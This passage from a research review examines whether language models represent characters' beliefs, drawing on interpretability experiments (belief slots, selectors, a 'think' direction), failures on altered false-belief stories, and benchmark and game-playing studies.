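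For groups in the middle, the models relied more on two other methods. They looked up the group that contained the name in the question, or they followed a pointer to the answer word itself. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three methods in one formula, its predictions agreed 95% with the network's next-word probabilities. The order-based account fits a story with two characters, but a novel would probably require the other methods too.

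Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether a network updates its record as a story unfolds. They gave CodeLlama-13B a description of the contents of seven boxes, added instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ended with "Box 1 contains the". Probes trained on the vector at the final "the" detected whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But they identified which box held a given object less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing.

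So the network apparently gathers information about a box only when it needs it to continue the text, instead of keeping track of all the boxes. This fits the idea of looking back on demand. Tang and colleagues also found that when an object is removed from a box, the network marks the object's name for suppression everywhere instead of only in that box. From this they predicted several kinds of error, which they then confirmed. If networks treat stories like Sean's the same way, they may have no record of his belief until the words "Sean thinks" appear.

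### One slot for stated and inferred beliefs

Steele and colleagues studied how a network separates a belief from a fact that contradicts it, using very short texts about colours. One text begins "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and continues with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Most of their experiments used base models, including Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

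The researchers first asked whether networks represent asserted beliefs, like Anna's, in the same way as derived ones, like Carol's when she has seen Anna paint the cup but has not seen Ben paint it. In both cases, the model has to name a colour.

For each kind of belief, the researchers had an algorithm search for eight directions in the network's activity that control the answer. The search uses pairs of texts with different answers, such as "blue" for the first and "red" for the second. The algorithm takes the network's activity on the first text and replaces the part that lies along the chosen directions with the corresponding part from the second. It then adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to make the answer change to "red" as reliably as possible.

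The researchers then tested whether the directions they had found for asserted beliefs also controlled derived beliefs, and vice versa. On a scale where 0 means no more effect than random directions and 1 means as much control as over the kind of belief the directions came from, the base models scored between 0.74 and 0.97. The two sets of eight directions overlapped in about three dimensions. Steele and colleagues conclude that both kinds of belief fill the same "value slot", a small part of the network's activity that records which colour someone has in mind.

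In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions for derived beliefs still controlled asserted beliefs well (0.89), but the score for controlling derived beliefs with the directions for asserted ones fell to 0.47. The researchers suggest that tuning enlarged the part of the representation involved in inference. The tuned OLMo 2 model didn't show this imbalance, so tuning doesn't always cause it.

Both kinds of belief end up in the same slot, but they get there differently. When the researchers edited the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B switched its answer to Ben's colour in 99% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B did so at almost the same rate. For asserted beliefs, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases.

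This is strong evidence that the models use the information about who saw whom, but they may use it in a simple way. Each text has only one observer, so a network could find the name after "sees" and give the colour that this person used, without connecting either to Carol. Steele and colleagues suppose that a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe fills the slot for derived beliefs, but they say they have not traced this step inside the network.

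They also tested whether the model follows a belief stated in the text or one implied by what the character saw when the two conflict. They used GPT-4o mini, a post-trained model whose internal activity they could not examine. If the text stated a character's belief and the character then saw someone paint the object a different colour, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If the character did not see the object being painted, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. When the text restated the belief after the character had seen the object being painted, the model always gave the stated colour. A model that always named the latest colour, or always preferred what the character saw, would not produce this pattern.

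### Where belief and fact separate

Changing the slot affected answers about the cup's real colour nearly as much as answers about what Anna thinks, which suggests that the slot doesn't hold beliefs in particular. Directions that the researchers found using questions about beliefs had 89% to 95% as much control over factual answers, and the reverse was also true. (The paper's table gives 87% for OLMo-2-7B.) The result held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen2.5-14B when the texts described materials instead of colours.

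The slot may record the colour in a particular clause, whether that clause describes a belief or a fact. If so, the network must separate the two somewhere else. Steele and colleagues found that it does so at the end of the question, where a second component, which they call a router, determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one.

The researchers designed this test so that a selector (an instruction to report the belief) and a copied colour would produce different answers. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. If the text ends with only "The cup is", models usually complete it with "red". The researchers took activity from another text, in which someone believes that a different object is green, and inserted a small part of it at the last token of the text about Anna. A copied colour would make the model output "green", while a selector would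 make it output "blue". All three base models below gave the believed colour every time. The same method also worked in the opposite direction, from belief to fact.

| Base model | Belief answers correct | Factual answers correct | Slot's control over the other kind of answer | Answers changed by the right selector | Relative effect of the wrong selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 1–16% |
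| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 87% | 100% | 0–1% |

The last column shows that beliefs and facts have separate selectors. Using the fact selector to bring out a belief, or the reverse, had little or no effect, and the two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular.

To test whether the network normally depends on the selectors, the researchers also removed each one from otherwise unmodified runs. When they removed the belief selector from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero, and it tended to give the real colour instead. Removing the selector for facts reduced factual accuracy from 100% to 2.2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 60% to zero on beliefs and from 77% to 2% on facts. Removing the wrong selector or random directions made little difference.

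Among the experiments on networks' internals, this one comes closest to showing that a base model relies on a specific component to report a belief that conflicts with a stated fact. The base models needed a few solved examples before each question because they otherwise tended to repeat the latest colour. These examples were again worded differently from the test items. It is less certain that learning to predict ordinary text produced the selector, because OLMo 2's mid-training included instruction data and the researchers did not test earlier checkpoints.

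One of Steele and colleagues' checks failed in the Qwen models. Inserting the belief selector into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. They think the inserted activity was slightly unlike anything the network normally produces at that point. This problem matters less for the removal test, which doesn't insert activity from another text. In Mistral, the check was uninformative because random directions did about as well.

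The selector is not specific to beliefs about the world. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, beliefs about other people's beliefs seem to fill the same slot. The researchers could test whether they also share a selector in only one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, and there these beliefs had their own selector. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports that paintings, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations share much of the same machinery. These results don't settle whether machinery this general counts as representing anyone's mind.

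### A perfect probe that points to the wrong place

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the vectors at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify whether each colour came from a clause about a belief or a clause about reality. The probe was 100% accurate at every layer from 1 to 28. With shuffled labels, it did no better than chance.

The slot that controls the answer at these words works the same way for beliefs and facts, though a researcher who had only the probe might conclude that the network separates them there. Intervening only on the slot might suggest that the network doesn't separate them at all. Steele and colleagues found the selector only because they also intervened at the end of the question.

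The probe did so well because the colour in "Anna believes the cup is blue" comes shortly after "believes", and attention can carry traces of that word to "blue" in the first layers. The probe detects these traces whether or not the network uses them.

But the network may well use them. To answer "blue" and not "red", attention heads at the end of the question have to find the right colour word, so something at each word must distinguish it from the other. In the terms Prakash and colleagues use, the information that the probe detects could be the address, and the selector could be the pointer that matches it. Steele and colleagues also suggest that the selector could be a pointer, but say they would have to examine how attention heads compare tokens before they could conclude that it is one. In their companion paper, they are less cautious and describe the lookback and the selector as two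 stages of one mechanism.

### Between three and seven billion weights

Steele and colleagues chose models with at least 7 billion weights because smaller ones failed the task about Carol and the two painters. Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B either favoured the latest colour or answered unreliably. Three models with 7 billion weights, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, solved the task whichever painter came last.

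Only the Qwen family appears on both sides of this apparently sharp threshold, and the other models differ in their training data as well as their size. The threshold also depends partly on how the model is prompted, since Qwen2.5-3B could do this task once it had seen solved examples. The examples did not help it keep Anna's belief apart from the cup's real colour, so the threshold for that ability is more likely to reflect a real difference between the models.

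The result for Qwen2.5-3B seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' tests of stated beliefs, but the prompts differed. Theirs contained only one of the two answers, whereas the colour task contains both, so the model has to keep track of which clause each one came from. On their queries, like the ones about James and the World Cup final, Qwen2.5-3B reported the belief correctly 97% of the time and the true fact every time. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 84% of the time on beliefs and 90% on facts.

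The separate attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in Pythia have counterparts in OLMo and Qwen models, but these don't establish that small models have something like the two selectors. In the two smallest Qwen models, the head that matters most for reporting a belief is in the first layer. Heads there can compare only individual words and their positions, because no earlier layer has combined words into anything larger. Such a head could help copy "Los Angeles" from the prompt but could not work out from a story what somebody saw.

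On the stories about moved objects, OLMo 2's 7-billion-weight model did little better than chance after its first training stage, and the largest Pythia model did no better than chance, so seven billion weights is not a general threshold for belief tracking. The colour texts are much simpler than those stories, and Steele and colleagues built all of them from a few sentence patterns. They describe their experiments as controlled tests of a mechanism rather than a broad measure of what models can do. Neither they nor Prakash and colleagues traced how a base model processes a story about a moved object, like the one about Sean's book.

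## Where does the belief tracking break down?

The 192 passages share one plot, so a model could do fairly well on them by learning how such stories usually go. Researchers test whether a model responds to what a character could know by altering the story so that the usual ending is wrong.

### Transparent bags and a cat on a box

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two tests that GPT-3.5 had passed in Kosinski's first study and changed the story in each in four ways. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Most of the changes give Sam or John a way to know the truth, and one switches the question to Mark, who knows where the cat is because he moved it.

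GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, mostly kept giving the old answer. The table shows the probability it gave to the wrong word ("chocolate", or the cat's first location) after endings that mention a belief, such as "She believes that the bag is full of" or "John thinks that the cat is in the", and after endings that don't, such as "She loves eating" or "John will look for the cat in the".

| Change to the story | Wrong word, belief named | Wrong word, belief not named |
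|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

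GPT-3.5's only right answer was "popcorn" after "She loves eating" in the story with the transparent bag, and even that depended on the prompt's spacing. An earlier version of the paper reported an error there too, because an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag" made GPT-3.5 prefer "chocolate".

Some of the altered stories are less clear than they look. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no more reason to expect popcorn than chocolate. All four cat stories also keep a sentence saying that the returning characters don't know what happened while they were away. In the version with the phone call, that sentence seems to conflict with what Mark has just told John.

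Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the earlier successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it memorised the small ones. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 had a general ability, but eight hand-picked stories can't show how often it failed.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy et al., 2023) applied the same kinds of change to more of Kosinski's stories. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the other person. It scored zero when the containers were transparent or when "in" was changed to "on". The older text-davinci-002 had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two changes, respectively, even though it did worse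 than GPT-4 on the standard plot. The set contains only 73 versions of the moved-object stories, so each percentage is based on few examples.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the errors. People rarely write about the obvious, such as someone looking into a transparent bag and correctly identifying the popcorn. A text predictor would therefore learn to expect the surprising version, in which the character is wrong. Tuning may also teach models to treat every detail of a request as relevant, so they may give weight to a misleading label even when the character can't read it.

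Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with the altered stories in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They confirmed that GPT models did poorly, but their 757 human participants also failed on half of the changes. So failing one of these stories doesn't by itself show that a reader can't reason about beliefs.

### From looking to knowing

One reply to these results is that models track beliefs well enough but have too little knowledge of the physical world. They might fail to infer, for example, that a person can see through a transparent bag. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding the missing inferences to the story one at a time. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model must identify whether she loves eating ice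 cream or jam. The table shows accuracy over 14 such stories, with 20 answers to each.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
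| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what it says | – | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

The last two rows are controls, which Pi and colleagues ran only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they were using. Having Anna recognise "what it says" makes the story just as long and puts the label just as far from the question, but it helped little. Having her visualise the contents also brings her mind into the story, but it helped less than having her recognise them. The improvement to 90% therefore seems to depend on what Anna recognises.

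Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that the errors come mostly from models' limited knowledge of the world, since a network that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. The table gives little support to that reading, because explaining what "transparent" means did not help at all. The sentence that helped most states that Anna recognises the contents, so the model no longer has to work out what she knows from what she looked at, which is a large part of tracking beliefs. In the terms used for Anna's blue cup, the added sentence turns a derived belief into something close to an asserted one.

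Pi and colleagues reach a similar view. They argue that GPT-4 must be doing more than matching familiar stories, because their improved versions of the stories were no closer to Kosinski's originals than the versions it failed. But they also say a reasoner with a robust grasp of other minds would have made the inference without help.

These experiments used models released by 2023, and later ones may well pass. Ullman expected this, and warned that once researchers publish the alterations, they can end up in developers' training data, which would make a newer model's success on the transparent bag hard to interpret. The effect of the word "thinks" is better evidence about current text predictors, because researchers have measured it in base models whose training data they could search.

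### A high score from a nearly fixed answer

In Ullman's table, the wrong answer was always more likely when the ending named a belief. Tests on the 192 passages show a similar effect when the final sentence uses an explicit cue ("Sean thinks") instead of an implicit one ("Sean goes to get").

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report OLMo 2's accuracy at the end of its first training stage for each combination of cue and condition. The table below converts their figures into the percentage of passages in which the model chose the object's original location, which is correct only if the character missed the move. Each percentage is based on 48 passages.

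| Model and cue | Missed the move | Saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, explicit | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 1 billion, implicit | 25% | 23% | 2 points |
| 7 billion, explicit | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 7 billion, implicit | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 13 billion, explicit | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 13 billion, implicit | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 32 billion, explicit | 98% | 65% | 33 points |
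| 32 billion, implicit | 83% | 25% | 58 points |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-weight model got 93.8% of the false-belief passages right but only 18.8% of the matching true-belief passages, because it chose the original location in 81% of those too. It chose that location only about 13 percentage points more often when the character had not seen the move than when the character had.

Without "thinks", the same model scores lower on false-belief passages, at 54.2%. But it was right on 89.6% of the true-belief passages, so what the character saw shifted its answers by about 44 points. Its average accuracy across the two conditions was 72% without the word and 56% with it. A study that used only false-belief stories would have wrongly ranked the result with "thinks" higher.

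The faux pas test that Strachan and colleagues gave to models has the same weakness, because it always asks whether the speaker knew the awkward fact, and the right answer is always no. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible without realising that Jill has just bought them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored higher than people on this test, but when the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, the results suggested that the model was simply biased towards saying no.

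The effect of "thinks" on OLMo 2 depends on how often a model chooses the original location without the word. The 7-billion-parameter model hardly ever did, so its answers could barely differ between the conditions. Adding "thinks" made it choose that location more often and increased the difference. In the two biggest models, the word made the original location so common an answer that the difference shrank. "Thinks" seems to push models toward the original location whatever the character saw. Log odds would measure sensitivity better here because they can change even when the model's preferred answer doesn't.

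The 12-billion-weight Pythia model responded to the word "thinks" without responding to what the character saw, which is further evidence that the push is separate from belief tracking. In the averages over training that Rivière and colleagues report, the model chose the original location in 40% of passages with "thinks", whether the character had missed the move or seen it. With the implicit cue, it chose that location in 29% of passages when the character had missed the move and 32% when the character had seen it.

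The effect also appears in other model families. Across 17 models from six families, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the explicit cue helped on false-belief passages and hurt on true-belief ones, and that this pattern was strongest in base models.

### Adding and subtracting a "think" direction

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then looked for a direction in the network's activity that carries the effect. They used the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, which showed a large gap between the two cues. For each pair of passages that differed only in the cue, they subtracted the implicit version's activity at the last token from the explicit version's. They averaged these differences over eleven of the twelve stories and steered the model on the twelfth with the average, so the direction contained nothing specific to the test story.

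Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12. Its effects on accuracy were:

| Passage | Adding the direction | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue | Raised accuracy | Lowered it |
| False belief, explicit cue | Lowered it | Lowered it |
| True belief, implicit cue | Lowered it | Raised it |
| True belief, explicit cue | Little effect | Raised it |

Nearly all of these results are consistent with the direction pushing the model towards the original location. The exception is that adding it to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that accuracy there was already near its maximum, and suggest that adding the direction on top of the effect of "thinks" disrupted the model.

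They conclude that this "think vector" drives the behaviour. The direction can change answers on stories that the researchers did not use to find it, but whether it represents "thinks" is less certain. The two endings also differ in the rest of their wording, since one describes where the book *is* and the other describes where Sean *goes to get* it *from*. A direction for fetching things, with its sign reversed, might have had similar effects. Replacing only the verb, for instance with "knows", would separate these possibilities. The model was also instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that training on prediction alone produced the direction, though the behaviour was there before tuning.

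### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Linguists offer a reason why "thinks" might have such an effect. "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" takes for granted that Bo went, while "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" does not. A speaker who was sure that Bo had gone would normally say "knows", so choosing "thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition, and it works much as "some students passed" hints that others failed.

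If writers use "thinks" mostly when a character and the narrator disagree, a text predictor should learn to expect disagreement after that word. So the error in true-belief stories may come from a reasonable inference about the writer. A storyteller who has just said that Sean watched the book go into the basket has little reason to add what Sean *thinks*, unless his belief will turn out to be false. We can't tell from the results whether the network infers anything about the storyteller or has only learned which words tend to follow "thinks".

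People show the same bias. Trott and colleagues had noticed it in an OpenAI model in 2022, predicted that human readers would show it too, and tested the prediction on 613 people, who each completed one of the passages. The odds that a person named the original location were nearly three times as high with "thinks" as without it. The median effect across the 41 models was almost the same.

What the character saw affected people much more than any of the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that a network can learn the conventional meaning of "thinks" from how people use the word, but may need to represent the situation to track who saw what. On this account, models fail where people succeed because what the character saw has too little effect on the models to outweigh the cue from the verb.

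That can't be the whole explanation for OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights. By Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures, "thinks" raised its odds of choosing the original location about 37-fold in the true-belief passages and about 13-fold in the false-belief ones. Its bias is in the same direction as people's but far stronger. This fits a trend among the 41 models, where the word tended to affect larger ones more.

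### The character who moved the object

Rivière and colleagues based a simple check on the fact that the person who moves an object always knows where it is. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. They replaced David's name with Marta's in the final sentence and made the same change in all 192 passages, so the right answer was always the object's final location.

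When the sentence said "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights gave the original location the higher probability on average. The only other model to make this mistake was the smallest Pythia, which has 14 million weights. OLMo 2 also favored the original location more when David had missed the move, although what David knew has no bearing on what Marta knows. The verb had the larger effect, about 3.2 on a log-odds scale where each unit doubles the odds, compared with about 1.35 for David's knowledge.

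The model usually named the right person when asked who had moved the object, yet it attributed a false belief to that person, who couldn't have had one. Like its failure to name the character who first put the object away, this inconsistency suggests that the model doesn't work out beliefs from a single record of who did what.

GPT-3.5 made the same error in Ullman's story about the cat. It gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket, but only 54% that he would look for it there. Ullman suspected that the model's training data contained so many stories of this type that it predicted anyone would look where the object wasn't. The OLMo 2 results suggest more specific causes: the verb, and confusion between what the two characters know.

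"Marta thinks the wine is in the" is a strange way to continue a story in which Marta has just put the wine in the fridge, and human readers might also suspect a twist. Rivière and colleagues did not test people on these sentences, so it is unclear how much of the error is specific to models. The influence of David's knowledge is harder to explain this way, because the sentence about Marta is equally strange whether or not David saw her.

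### How far the best current models reach

Stronger models do much better on many of these tasks, but they have all gone through post-training, so their successes are weak evidence of what prediction alone can produce. Their failures are more informative because they show which parts of belief tracking remain hard even after post-training.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can list what every character in a story believes, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. It uses 895 short stories with 22,343 statements labelled as either facts about the world or beliefs. Another model judged how well each list matched a reference list. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs, though it answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly.

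Some models answered every question about a story correctly but, when listing the characters' beliefs, still listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was away. Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions.

In a separate part of the test, models had to classify the reference statements. When asked whether the information was private, shared by some characters or known to all, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each agreed with the reference label 66.9% of the time, while a much smaller Mistral model agreed 74.6% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini did better on how deeply a belief was nested, which they correctly identified more than 95% of the time.

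Deeper nesting did not make classification steadily harder. Averaged over models and questions, accuracy was 72.2% for what one character believes about the world and 75.3% for beliefs about beliefs. Only 0.5% of the statements reached a third level, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol believes, so these results do not show that models can follow long chains of belief. The harder part seems to be working out who had access to which information. OLMo 2 made this kind of mistake about David and Marta.

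The exact scores may be unreliable because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 72.9 against human annotators' lists on a small validation set. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced the judge with a different model, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking changed little. The stories are also short and self-contained, so the test does not measure whether a model can remember who was present for each remark in a long conversation and track how several people's beliefs change as they talk.

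A model can describe what someone expects and still fail to use that information when it acts. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this with repeated games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so a player did well by anticipating its next move.

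GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, which was not significantly different from the 67 people who played. Three other models did much worse, but improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice first:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
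| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |

Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning about the opponent. That is plausible for GPT-4.1, but Gemini earned more while predicting the employer's choices worse than chance. Groups of players that switched between working and shirking more often also earned more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

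GPT-5's results in the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, are stronger evidence. It played three kinds of opponent that reasoned to different depths about what the player would do. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to match, and it outperformed people. But the prompts included the earlier choices in the game, so GPT-5 did not have to work out from a story who had seen what, which models often fail to do in the altered stories.

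## Does the captured structure amount to representing mental states?

The failures on altered stories suggest that networks have learned associations with stock plots and with verbs such as "thinks". A text predictor could pick up many weak cues from thousands of stories without memorising any of them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example of a cue unrelated to plots. If Sally moves Anne's fork from the kitchen to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Learned associations could also explain why OLMo 2 attributed a false belief to Marta, who had moved the wine herself.

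A more generous explanation is that networks have a general mechanism for tracking which property belongs to which thing in which context. Predicting stories requires such tracking for dreams, flashbacks and rumours as well as for beliefs, so training would reward it even if no character were ever mistaken. On this view, a network treats "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as it treats "In the painting, the cup is blue". That would explain why the same slot holds both believed and real colours.

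The most ambitious explanation is that networks have a partial model of other minds, with variables for what people see, believe and want that together predict what they say and do. Some of the best evidence from prediction alone comes from the largest OLMo 2 model. After its first training stage, it usually predicted different actions for characters who had seen an object move and characters who hadn't. A model that relied only on how such stories usually end would have given the same answer in both cases, though one that also relied on phrases about a character's absence might not have.

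These explanations can both be partly true, since a network could build a model of minds out of general machinery, but they predict different results. If the network handles beliefs with general machinery, changing how it handles beliefs should also change how it handles paintings. If it has a model of minds, disabling that model should harm social reasoning more than other abilities, and the network's predictions of what people will do should be consistent with its inferences about their reasons.

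### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

Steele and colleagues tested the prediction about paintings in their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, which starts from a disagreement in linguistics. Formal semantics treats beliefs, paintings, hypothetical situations and the past separately because they support different inferences. For example, if Mark Twain was ill yesterday, then Samuel Clemens was too, since they were the same man, but someone can believe that Twain was ill without believing that Clemens was. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued instead that all these contexts involve one operation, in which the speaker opens a "mental space" where a familiar object can have different properties.

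The texts gave an object one colour in reality and another in a different context, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." As with stated and inferred beliefs, the researchers found eight directions that controlled the answer for one kind of context and tested them, unchanged, on the others. On the same scale, from 0 (no better than random directions) to 1 (full control), the average score was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B.

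The researchers decided in advance to call the mechanism shared if the score reached 0.7. Qwen and Falcon only just passed, and both fell below 0.7 in at least one of three repetitions. Sentences about the future, which the researchers left out of the search, provide better evidence. Directions found using sentences about the past changed the answer in 81% to 90% of these sentences, compared with about 30% for random directions.

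Paintings, not beliefs, were the outlier among the contexts. Directions transferred slightly better between beliefs and hypothetical situations than between other pairs of different kinds. However, the experiment didn't include inferences like the one about Twain and Clemens, so it doesn't show that networks treat beliefs like other contexts in every respect.

The shared directions may also carry less information than the paper's title suggests. Each text in the transfer test described reality and only one alternative, so a signal meaning "give the colour that isn't the real one" would have been enough to pass. When a text contained two alternatives, such as what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models used separate selectors for them, and neither selector worked for the other belief. Steele and colleagues leave open how far this separation extends to other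 pairs of contexts.

Shared machinery is not enough for a model to track beliefs. Pythia-2.8B had the highest transfer score of the three models but could not infer what Carol believed from which painter she had seen. General machinery may be enough to keep stated beliefs apart from facts, but inferring a belief also requires working out what someone thinks from what they saw.

The result of that step also seems to go into a format shared with other kinds of inference. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions that controlled inferred beliefs also almost completely controlled inferred colours in paintings. This finding concerns where the network puts its answer and doesn't establish whether the inference itself uses anything specific to minds.

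### Disabling the units that respond to stories about minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for units that support both reasoning about mental states and pragmatic reasoning, such as working out what a speaker implies. They borrowed their method from neuroscience. Researchers find brain regions involved in thinking about minds by comparing activity while people read about false beliefs with activity while they read about outdated photographs. Both kinds of story contain outdated information, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to think about what somebody believes.

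In one story from the version for language models, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a control story, a printed bus schedule still shows the old departure time. GPT-5 wrote 100 new items for each condition. Other sets of items covered communicative intentions, economic games and moral judgement.

The researchers studied 20 models, including base and tuned versions from four families. They selected the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units, and set them to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units that had responded least differently. The table shows the estimated harm, averaged over models and ways of selecting units, with 95% intervals in brackets.

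| Ability tested | Harm from disabling the selected units | Additional harm over disabling the comparison units |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about mental states | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatic reasoning | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| General language ability | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | – |

These are regression coefficients. If they are in log odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, a harm of 0.30 would lower a model's accuracy from 60% to about 53%. The additional harm of 0.07 would be less than two percentage points.

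The selected units matter for both abilities, but disabling the comparison units caused about three quarters as much harm. The harm to pragmatic reasoning was not reliably greater than the harm to general language ability (difference 0.17, interval −0.07 to 0.41). In a further analysis, disabling the selected units harmed entity tracking (keeping track of where objects are) about as much as it harmed social reasoning. This is at least as consistent with the units supporting general processing as with their modelling minds.

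Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. They note that it depends on whether the datasets measure the intended abilities, and that social and pragmatic tasks may both draw on general intelligence. They were also puzzled that units selected with stories about communicative intentions, which should be closest to pragmatics, did not show the predicted effect. Units selected with stories about false beliefs and economic games produced most of the additional harm.

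Their comparison of 48 models has the same ambiguity. Accuracy on mental-state tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tasks (r = 0.68) and predicted it better than tests of grammar and sentence entailment did. Differences in the models' general reasoning ability would also produce this pattern.

### Do predictions of actions fit inferences from them?

Someone with a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions can use it both to predict what a person will do and to explain what the person did. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and explanations agree. The test requires only that GPT-4o be consistent with itself, not that it reason like a person.

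In the test, John stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what John believes is in each container, which fruit he likes and what the containers really hold, and GPT-4o predicts where he will go. Other prompts say where John went and ask what he believes, what he likes, or both. For fixed desires and contents, Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

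P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

GPT-4o's predictions about actions, combined with how likely each belief was beforehand, imply what it should infer about beliefs. Its actual inferences did not correlate positively with the implied ones. The researchers repeated the test with a film festival, where Alex chooses between films starting in 5 and 90 minutes. In that test, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, but only 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for beliefs and desires together. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's social skills do not come from a causal model of other minds.

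That conclusion is stronger than the results support. In a more lenient test, the researchers fed each inferred mental state back to GPT-4o and checked whether the model then predicted the original action. In the film version, it did for 81% of beliefs, 84% of desires and 89% of joint inferences. The researchers discount this result because many mental states could explain either action. But the design paired each situation with both actions, so inferences that ignored the action would have passed only about half the time.

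Under the stricter measure, every belief also seems to be equally likely beforehand, since the prior in the researchers' formula doesn't depend on the belief. But the prompts include what is really on offer, and it is reasonable to expect people to be right about that more often than wrong. This mismatch could partly explain why the correlation in the film version was much lower for beliefs than for desires.

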